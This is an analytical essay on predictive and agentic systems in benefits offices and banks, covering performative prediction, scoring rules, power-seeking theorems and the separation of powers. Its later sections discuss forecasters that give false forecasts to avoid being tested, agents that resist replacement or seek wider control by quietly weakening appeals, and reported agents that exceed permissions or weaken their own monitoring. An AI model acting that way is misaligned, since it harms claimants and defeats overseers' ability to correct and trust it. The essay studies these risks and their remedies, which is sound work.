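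With only 67 flags, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 16% and 38% by chance. The office would do better to draw 400 claims at random from the flagged ones and 600 from the rest, which would narrow the range to about four percentage points either side. Since the office knows how likely each claim was to be chosen, it can weight the results to describe the full caseload. Measuring how much fraud the model misses requires checking many more files, because only one unflagged claim in about 470 is fraudulent and a sample of 600 would turn up only one or two.

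The auditors have to establish the facts for themselves. If they can see the model's score, it may influence their judgment. If they treat an unanswered letter as fraud, as Michigan's software did, the audit will repeat the error it was supposed to find. Audits also burden people nobody suspects, since in a simple random sample of 1,000 claims, about 980 honest households would have to produce documents. A police force could do something similar by assigning 10 of every 100 patrols by lottery and training its software only on what those patrols find.

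Even a perfect audit measures the world after the model has affected it. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to people its model considers risky, and some of them default because of the extra interest. An audit would confirm those defaults. To find out how many people would have repaid on ordinary terms, the bank would have to offer those terms to a random sample of the people its model considers risky. It would then be randomising how it treats people as well as whom it audits.

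### Performative prediction

The loan example comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, which gives a mathematical theory of predictions that change what they predict. Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case has a set probability of turning up. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ), the distribution map, for the cases that result when the bank uses that model. They then define the model's performative risk:

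PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

The loss is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its forecasts and the cases used to test them.

In this theory, a model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

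Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe loans. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. When it treats everyone alike, borrowers in one group have a 70% chance of default and borrowers in the other have a 30% chance. The bank then sets interest rates according to its forecasts. The real chance of default rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points that a forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points that it is below.

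The bank's first model forecasts that 70% of the riskier group will default, and 74% do. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The forecasts soon settle at 75%, and 75% of the group default, so the model is stable. Its forecasts match the bank's records, which contain no sign that the default rate would be 70% without the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Retraining reaches a stable point when the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to the model. Otherwise the forecasts may never settle.

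Another model has a lower error than the stable one. Suppose the bank forecasts 83.3% for the riskier group. The higher interest raises the default rate to 76.7%, so the forecast is almost 7 points too high. But the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. The bank forecasts 16.7% for the safer group, and 23.3% of them default. The model with the lowest error therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups and also makes the real difference larger.

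Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, apply the idea of performativity to public employment services. Suppose a model predicts jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers reserve good training courses for those at moderate risk because they believe high-risk people won't benefit. The high-risk jobseekers get no training and remain unemployed, as the model predicted. The model's measured accuracy stays high partly because the caseworkers withheld training. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them.

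### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to reduce performative risk. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the error θ would make on today's cases. A developer reduces it by learning, which means finding better patterns in the data. The part in brackets is the change in error from moving people to a new distribution, and reducing that part is called steering.

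The bank can calculate both terms. Replacing its stable model with the optimal one worsens the learning term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because 83.3% is a poor forecast for a group in which 75% currently default. The steering term is −0.0111, which more than offsets that increase, so the optimal model gets a better result overall by changing the borrowers.

This gain depends on how much the forecasts affect people. If they had no effect, the steering term would be zero, and the best model would be the most accurate description of the borrowers. If each 10 points in the forecast moved the real chance of default by 1 point instead of 2, the optimal model's advantage over the stable one would shrink by a factor of nearly seven, from 0.0042 to 0.0006.

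Powers to allocate and enforce can increase a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts. A company that only publishes a forecast about a borrower depends on someone else to act on it. If the company can also refuse her loan or set the interest rate, its forecast changes her position directly. If it can take money from her wages as well, it can cause the missed rent payment it has just predicted.

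Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this ability, called performative power. An organisation's performative power is the largest average change in people's data that any one of its available actions would cause. Giving the organisation a new power adds to those actions, so it cannot reduce performative power. Under some technical conditions, performative power also limits how much an organisation can gain from steering, so an organisation with none can improve its predictions only by learning. This is only an upper limit, so an agency with great power over people may still gain little from steering them.

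Their work is mostly about digital platforms, where competition limits performative power. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies offering identical services have none, because users can leave. Tailoring predictions to individuals increases performative power. A benefits office is usually a monopoly that makes decisions about individuals, and a claimant who dislikes its model cannot take her claim to another office.

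### The bank run

A forecaster's incentives are easiest to see when it makes a single public prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their savings. If the AI announces probability p, the real probability becomes:

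f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so the real probability equals the announced one. These are fixed points, forecasts that are correct when their own effects are included, so an honest forecaster could announce any of them.

The newspaper rewards the AI with the quadratic score, a standard scoring rule. The AI receives twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it gave to a run and to no run. If it announces a 90% chance of a run and one happens, it gets 1.8 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.98. If there is no run, it gets 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62.

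When announcements have no effect, a predictor earns the most on average under this rule by announcing its honest estimate. For example, if the real chance is fixed at 10%, announcing 10% earns 0.82 on average, compared with 0.80 for announcing 0% and 0.50 for announcing 50%. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. The rule loses this property here because the announcement changes the real chance.

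| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximises accuracy alone would cause the run, because announcing that a run is certain earns the highest score and makes a run 94.6% likely. The forecast isn't quite honest, but it gains more by making the outcome more certain than it loses by exaggerating. Among honest forecasts, one that the bank will probably survive and one that it will probably collapse both earn 0.82, so the score doesn't favour either.

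The newspaper's AI can influence the bank only through its readers. Suppose it could also freeze the bank's accounts, and so guarantee a run whenever it announced one. It would then score a perfect 1. It would also score 1 if it could guarantee every deposit and announced that there would be no run. A predictor with powers could therefore score just as well by bringing about a good outcome as a bad one. Since the score gives it no reason to choose the good outcome, somebody would have to add one.

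The bank run example uses one invented function, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point, even if only one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They also prove that the error has an upper limit, which rises in proportion to the forecaster's influence on events.

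A better scoring rule can help in some cases. If a question has only two possible answers and the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to a fixed point as they like. They prove that no rule can achieve this for questions with three or more answers. Even a forecast at a fixed point may be one where the bank has a 90% chance of collapse.

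### When a system would act on the incentive

A system won't necessarily steer outcomes just because doing so would raise its score. Developers train most predictive models on past records, which no new forecast can alter. This training rewards a model only for fitting those records, so it creates no direct pressure to steer. That pressure arises if the training objective counts the effects of the model's own predictions, or if someone selects models by how well they performed after deployment.

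Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) helped make this a topic of debate among AI safety researchers. In the story, people set up a forecasting system to be as accurate as possible, and it ends up interfering with the world. One worry in the story is that stocks will rise because the system predicts they will. The story is useful for thinking through how this might happen, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce such a system.

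Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the conditions with small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In the first, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. The program could reduce its later errors by making a worse prediction now. Programs that learned by ordinary training almost never did so.

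Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to accept less accuracy at first in order to make their later predictions easier. This happened even though the error formula had not changed, because programs that happened to make their later predictions easier did better and were copied.

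A second experiment showed that the incentive can also appear without selection between copies. A program played a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its next one. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. With one standard learning method, it nevertheless settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where its previous cooperation had already raised the reward, and the method wrongly attributed the higher reward to the current move.

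They also simulated a news recommender whose articles could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might pass a test for steering that a better version would fail.

These are all toy experiments, and the researchers built the opportunity to steer into each one. But the experiments show that a developer can introduce the incentive to steer without changing what the system is supposed to optimise. As a remedy, the researchers proposed repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's investment would benefit another. This mostly worked in the first two experiments but failed in the news simulation.

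A government could create the same selection pressure through procurement. Suppose two regions use models to forecast which tenants will fall behind on rent, and both models give each tenant in a group a 60% chance. The first region sends these tenants to an adviser, and only 30% fall behind. The second cuts their credit with the housing office, and 85% do. The average squared error is 0.30 in the first region and 0.19 in the second. A ministry that kept the more accurate system would choose the one that had harmed the tenants, even though neither model had a goal.

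Highly capable systems might not need this kind of selection. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. It might also learn from historical data to maximise accuracy, and keep doing so where its forecasts have effects. How likely this is depends on what training teaches the model to pursue, which is much less certain than the mathematics of the scores.

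### Asking what each action would do

Part of the problem is that a forecast such as "high risk" is ambiguous. Zezulka and Genin note that a caseworker could take it to mean that a jobseeker will stay unemployed unless she gets help, or that she will stay unemployed even with it. They recommend predicting what would happen under each available action. An employment office would then get one forecast for the jobseeker with training and another without it, and its staff could compare the two even if they disagreed about whom to help first.

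Hudson gives an example from intensive care in which such a forecast keeps patients from getting care that would save most of them. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low. With that forecast, these patients don't get the extra care, and nine in ten of them die.

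Asking for two forecasts, one for each action, doesn't remove the incentive. If the model honestly reports that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care, and the model's expected quadratic score is 0.68. But if the model falsely claims that 95% would die even with the care, the hospital withholds it, and the model's expected score rises to 0.82 because its 90% forecast is correct. Nobody tests the false claim, because the hospital doesn't provide the care. Hudson cites an earlier proof that, when the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, this problem affects a single predictor under every symmetric scoring rule, meaning every rule that doesn't favour some outcomes over others.

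Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the better action. If both predictors are honest, each receives zero whichever action the hospital takes, so neither gains by making the patient's future more certain. If one makes the false 95% claim while the other reports 20%, the hospital relies on the 20% and provides the care. The dishonest predictor scores −0.445 and the other scores 0.68, so the dishonest one receives −1.125.

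Hudson proves that with this scoring, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and the predictors are honest about that action. In an equilibrium, no predictor could gain by changing its forecast while the others kept theirs. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

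In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, some models were trained in the usual way, but with credit for their influence on the decision. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. This training also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

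The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In practice, one predictor may have better data than another, though the simulation still worked when the predictors disagreed somewhat. The decision-maker also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a hospital asks only about "extra care", a predictor might still influence which kind of care the patient gets.

For a combined system, the most important assumption in Hudson's method is that predictors can affect the outcome only by influencing the decision-maker's choice. Suppose two predictors both know that a bank has a 50% chance of a run, but one of them can secretly freeze its accounts. That predictor can forecast a certain run and then cause it, scoring 1 while its honest rival scores 0.5, so competition now rewards interference. Demski's story raises a similar worry about prediction markets, where a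 trader can profit by betting on an unlikely event and making it happen. Rules against insider trading exist partly to stop a chief executive from betting against the company and then ruining it. Hudson's method can therefore remove the incentive to influence outcomes from a system that advises a hospital or a benefits office, but not if the system can also act without the decision-maker.

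## Whether systems with goals seek control

Scoring a forecaster on accuracy can give it a reason to influence events. An AI agent with a task has a more direct reason, because its task requires it to do so. If the benefits office put an agent in charge and told it to minimise fraud, the agent could do this better with more data, wider powers and fewer people able to overrule it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it would therefore seek these advantages.

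An agent has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they bring about some result. The argument doesn't require the agent to have feelings or ambition.

### Instrumental convergence

People with different aims all find money useful, so you can guess that a stranger wants more of it without knowing what they would spend it on. Omohundro (2007) made a similar argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, and called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

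The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers have treated most of these as forms of power.

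At the benefits office, an agent told to minimise fraud would do better with direct access to employers' payroll records. So would an agent told to pay every valid claim within a week, even though it is looking for reasons to pay claims rather than refuse them. If the thesis is right, the office could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing exactly what goal its training had produced.

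### Power on a small graph

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a set of states, with rules for how each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time.

In the paper's main example, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutting down is permanent. Going left leads to two states, but the agent can remain in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step. Going right also leads to two states, and the agent can remain in either.

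They define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could collect from then on, taken over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best total reward starting from s − reward at s itself]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent values later rewards almost as much as earlier ones, the results are:

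| Position | What the agent can do from there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing else | 0.50 |
| Left | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.58 |
| Right | Stay in either of two states | 0.67 |

A random number between 0 and 1 averages 0.50, and the larger of two averages 0.67. Power here means having good options whatever the goal is.

An agent rewarded only for being shut down would shut down, so the theorem is about "most" reward functions, which Turner and colleagues define by swapping rewards between states. Suppose that shutting down leads to one final state, staying on gives a choice of two, and the three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is better in the other four. With 100 final states and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in 1% of the possible orders.

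"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) compares two actions, where the first leads to a copy of the options the second offers, and perhaps more. It proves that, under certain conditions, if a reward function's rewards are swapped between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the first action as the second. It follows that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, as long as the agent can end up in other states.

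The proof assumes a finite world and an agent that can see the whole state it is in and always acts optimally. Trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The theorem also counts every swap equally, whereas developers try to choose a good reward function.

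Even within the model, the most powerful position isn't always the best choice. In one example, one route leads to a power of 0.75 and another to 0.67, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

### When power predicts a choice

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which is a set of outcomes and their probabilities. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has.

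He then imagines an agent with random values that gets the best result it can by those values. The values favour no outcome in advance and could take any pattern except complete indifference. He compares two positions using four definitions of "more power".

| The first position gives more power if | Choice of an agent with random values |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the second does, and others | More likely to choose the first |
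| It extends the second's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose the first |
| It offers all the second does and more, once some outcomes trade places | At least as likely to choose the first |
| It extends the second's lotteries in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | More likely to choose the first |

So power is a convergent goal in a limited sense. The first definition covers survival, at least roughly, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if someone had destroyed it. It also covers free information, which an agent can always ignore.

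Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions often don't apply. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a 25% chance.

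An agent that wants only to avoid one of the ten outcomes should take the first power, because it then avoids that outcome for certain instead of 92% of the time. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict which power it would choose.

This uncertainty matters less when an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position would serve its goal better, whatever that goal is, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still not pursue it if its present prospects were good or if trying could leave it worse off. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent expects 0.5 if it keeps to its role, 0.95 if it gains near-complete control, and 0 if it tries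 and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 53%. If keeping to its role were worth 0.9, the threshold would be 95%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the related point that an AI has less reason to start a conflict with people instead of cooperating when it is less likely to win.

Tarsney doesn't discuss public administration, but his argument can be applied to it. To control what happens to a claimant, an agent that only scores claims would have to get past investigators, officials, the payment department and an appeal tribunal. A combined system that gathers the evidence, makes the finding, stops the money and collects the debt might have to get past only the tribunal. It has a smaller step left to take and a better chance of success. The convergence thesis should therefore predict more about a combined system than about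 a scoring model with the same goal.

Near-complete control of a benefits office is much less power than control of a country, and a legislature could still replace the system. But if the agent's goal concerns only benefit claims, control of the office may be nearly all the power that is useful to it. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the choice. A tribunal, however, limits the agent's power to stop payments because it can restore them, so the agent could gain power here only if the tribunal lost some.

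### From useful to pursued

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

He also asks what an agent with random desires would do. In a single choice between two actions, he finds that the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. An agent that favours having more choices might play Russian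 roulette if surviving each round gave it another choice and refusing to play ended the game.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has.

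Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what an agent might care about. In Gallow's model, the agent can care how a result came about. Low fraud with the tribunal open and low fraud with it closed are then different outcomes, and an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other. Tarsney's results apply when the more powerful position offers the same outcomes as the weaker one. He accepts that an agent could be averse to seeking power. But if nothing is known about its preferences, he thinks an attraction to power is just as likely, so the usefulness of power might still make the agent more likely to seek it than avoid it.

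For the benefits office, the answer depends on how developers train the agent. If they score it only on the amount of fraud, closing the tribunal changes the agent's score only if it changes the amount of fraud. If they also penalise interference with appeals, the agent may learn not to interfere.

### From pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

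1. Control would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue control.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim requires agents that care so little about other things that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power.

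People who believe the third claim often expect developers to give agents the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some degree. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. But he thinks much more argument is needed to show that mistakes like this would lead to agents that would disempower humanity, especially now that language models understand so much about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

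That test is weak evidence. GPT-4o is an old model, and a system's answers about what it would do may differ from what it does with real powers during a long task. An agent can also understand a moral reason without acting on it.

Thorstad's objections to the theorem are stronger. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and an agent might keep its options open to help people. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

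He also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by swapping rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would make him a robber, but he didn't avoid that by luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an agent's goals at random either.

Someone who believes in instrumental convergence can accept much of this. The argument about the benefits office doesn't assume that goals are random, because the office has chosen a goal that more control would help achieve. The probability of power-seeking doesn't have to be high, either. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. An agent could also do serious harm without disempowering humanity. If it quietly made appeals harder, it would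 fall far short of what Thorstad's third claim describes, but it would still have taken a power nobody had given it.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had entered computer systems without permission or weakened the monitoring of their own work. These cases show that agents can exceed their permissions while doing assigned tasks, but not that they were seeking control, because an agent that was only trying to get past obstacles might do the same things. The evidence would be stronger if agents regularly took powers that their current task didn't need.

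### An agent told to minimise fraud

The benefits office example can be used to test both sides of this debate. Suppose that the office's agent stops every flagged payment, and that half of the 4,900 honest households appeal and win. The other 2,450 lose their money for good. Suppose also that 180 fraudulent claimants win their appeals because the tribunal lacks evidence. The agent misses another 200 frauds, so the office pays 380 fraudulent claims in total.

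Three kinds of added control would let the agent reduce fraud. Access to bank records might reveal 100 of the frauds it misses. Ending appeals would keep the 180 fraudulent claimants from getting their money back. If it could refuse any claim without giving a reason, it could eliminate benefit fraud by stopping every payment.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent's goal also counts harm to honest households. It uses the same values as before, 10 units for stopping a fraud and 20 for wrongly stopping an honest household's money.

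| Extra control | More frauds stopped | More honest households losing money | Net value if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records | 100 | 0 | +1,000 |
| No appeals | 180 | 2,450 | −47,200 |
| Power to stop every payment | 380 | 95,550 | −1,907,200 |

An agent that counts only fraud has a reason to want all three, while one that counts both has a reason to want only the bank records. Omohundro and Bostrom seem to be right about data, which helps with either goal, and Thorstad seems to be right that an agent's other values can outweigh the usefulness of power. But neither goal includes privacy, so even the second agent has no reason to leave the bank records alone.

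A capable language model would probably infer that the office doesn't want it to stop every payment. It might be less clear that the office wouldn't want a shorter appeal deadline or a stricter rule about missing documents. Officials sometimes propose such measures themselves, and people designed the Michigan system that treated silence as evidence of fraud. An agent could therefore gain more control through changes that look like ordinary efficiency measures, without doing anything obviously wrong.

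Small differences in the instruction also matter. If the office judges the agent by how much fraud its records show, the agent could do best by checking fewer files. It would then have a reason to seek control over the records but collect less data. Or suppose the office plans to replace the agent with a system that would miss only 100 frauds. The agent has a reason to support the replacement if its goal is to reduce fraud overall, but a reason to resist if its goal is to stop as many frauds as possible itself.

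The office can restrain the agent by giving it a goal that counts harm to honest households, covers only this year's claims, and penalises any attempt by the agent to change its own powers. The office can also set rules, such as a fixed list of data sources or a ban on changing appeal deadlines. Rules are easier to check than goals, but an agent whose goal counts only fraud has a reason to look for ways around them. If it writes the letters, for example, it could obey a law protecting the right to appeal and still reduce appeals by making the letters hard to understand. An agent whose goal counts wrongful losses has much less reason to do this, but the office can't be certain that training has given the agent that goal, so it needs rules even if it thinks it has chosen the right goal.

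### Control that people hand over

A system can also gain control without seeking it. The benefits office connected its model to payments and debt collection to save time and staff, and Michigan gave its fraud software similar powers. Neither system needed a goal to get these powers, so the theorems about what agents would choose don't apply to either case.

It can be hard to tell an honest request for access from an attempt to gain control. Suppose the agent truthfully reports that bank records would help it stop 100 more frauds, and a manager approves the access. The agent's goal led it to ask, but a person with the authority to refuse made the decision. If the agent had left out the effect on privacy, or had shown the manager only the cases that supported its request, it would have been seeking control by influencing the person who grants it. The office could check for this by recording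 what the agent requests and what it tells managers, and by refusing some requests to see whether it tries to get the access another way.

The remedies also differ. The office has to restrain an agent that seeks control, but if managers keep giving the agent control, someone has to restrain the office, including any leaders who gain power through the system. A perfectly obedient agent would not solve the second problem, because it would accept whatever power it was given and use it as instructed.

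Giving a system control can also make it more dangerous if it later seeks more. An office might give an agent one power after another because the agent has never tried to exceed its role. A retrained version might have a different goal, and it would start with all the powers the office had given its predecessor.

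## Why administrations separate investigation, decision and enforcement

Splitting powers among several bodies would make it harder for an AI agent to take control of a benefits office. But governments split powers long before anyone worried about AI agents, and most of their reasons would apply even to an accurate system with no goals of its own.

James Madison gave the best-known argument for separating powers in Federalist No. 47, an essay he published in 1788 to win support for the new US Constitution. He called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people who held it were elected. His objection applied even to rulers who governed well, because everyone else would have only their goodwill to rely on. He thought the branches could share some functions, as long as nobody who held the whole power of one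 branch also held the whole power of another.

Many modern agencies write detailed rules, investigate people who may have broken them, and decide whether they did. Separation of functions within such an agency requires only that those who investigate or prosecute a case do not also judge it.

### Judging one's own case

The oldest reason for separating these roles is that people with a stake in a case tend to judge it badly. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing alcohol because the village mayor who tried him earned $12 that he would not have earned by acquitting him. Pride can be a stake too, since an investigator who has spent months on a case does not want to hear that the work was wasted.

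Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main law on how US federal agencies make decisions, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not decide it, advise the person who does, or supervise the judge who hears it. But the rule applies only where another law requires a formal hearing, and it exempts applications for a first licence and the heads of the agency. The commissioners who head the Federal Trade Commission, for example, can vote to charge a company, leave the hearing to a separate judge, and then decide the appeal from that judge's ruling.

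The Supreme Court accepted an even closer combination in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board was investigating Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions at a clinic in Milwaukee. After hearing witnesses in a closed session, the board announced a second hearing, on charges that included practising under another name, after which it could suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the second hearing because the board would be judging charges it had investigated. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and could keep an open mind, and it pointed out that judges often approve an arrest and later preside over the trial. Anyone who objects to such a combination has to show more than the combination itself, such as a decision-maker's financial stake in the outcome.

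Legislatures have practical reasons for letting one body combine these roles. A state may have few people who know enough medicine to judge a doctor, and two boards cost more than one. In US disability benefit hearings, a single judge gathers the evidence, questions the claimant and decides the claim, usually with no lawyer opposing it. This keeps the hearings cheap and informal. People who lose can also challenge the agency's decision in an independent court.

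This reasoning only partly applies to software. A model has no pride and makes no money from its decisions, so in that respect it may be a better judge of its own cases than an official. But the agency that runs it can still have a stake in the outcome if the agency's budget depends on the money the model saves. The Court also assumed that the second hearing might change the board's mind, since Larkin could call his own witnesses and question the board's. A model given the same file twice will normally reach the same conclusion, so a second stage helps only if it brings in new evidence or a different judge.

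### What a second check is worth

The benefits office's model wrongly flags 4,900 honest claimants. Suppose the office checks every flag again before it stops a payment, and the second check, like the first, catches 90% of frauds and wrongly suspects 5% of honest claimants. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second will wrongly confirm 5% of the 4,900 flags, and 245 honest claimants will lose their payments. If the office runs the same model again instead, all 4,900 will lose their payments.

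Most second checks fall somewhere in between. Models from two companies may have learned from the same old case files, and an official who has seen the score may simply go along with it. Statisticians measure this kind of overlap by correlation, which is 0 if one check's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if both checks go wrong on exactly the same people. For two checks that each suspect 5% of honest claimants:

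chance that the second check repeats a false flag = 0.05 + 0.95 × correlation

The table assumes the same correlation for missed frauds. The last column again adds 10 units for each fraud stopped and subtracts 20 for each honest household that loses its money.

| Correlation | Honest households losing money | Frauds stopped | Share of stops that are right | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 1,620 | 87% | +11,300 |
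| 0.2 | 1,176 | 1,656 | 58% | −6,960 |
| 0.4 | 2,107 | 1,692 | 45% | −25,220 |
| 1 | 4,900 | 1,800 | 27% | −80,000 |

An independent check lets 180 more frauds through, but it turns stopping payments from a very harmful policy into a useful one. This benefit disappears once the correlation between errors passes about 0.12. An office that buys a second model therefore needs to know how often that model is wrong on the claims the first model got wrong, which it can't learn from the second model's overall error rate.

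New information is the surest way to lower the correlation between errors, and it seems to have helped Allegheny County's call staff spot wrong scores. If an employer enters the wrong dates in the payroll records, every model that reads them could make the same mistake, but an official who phones the employer has a good chance of finding it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare, each year, the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details. This account comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated the process's replacement. The Commission's overview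 appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

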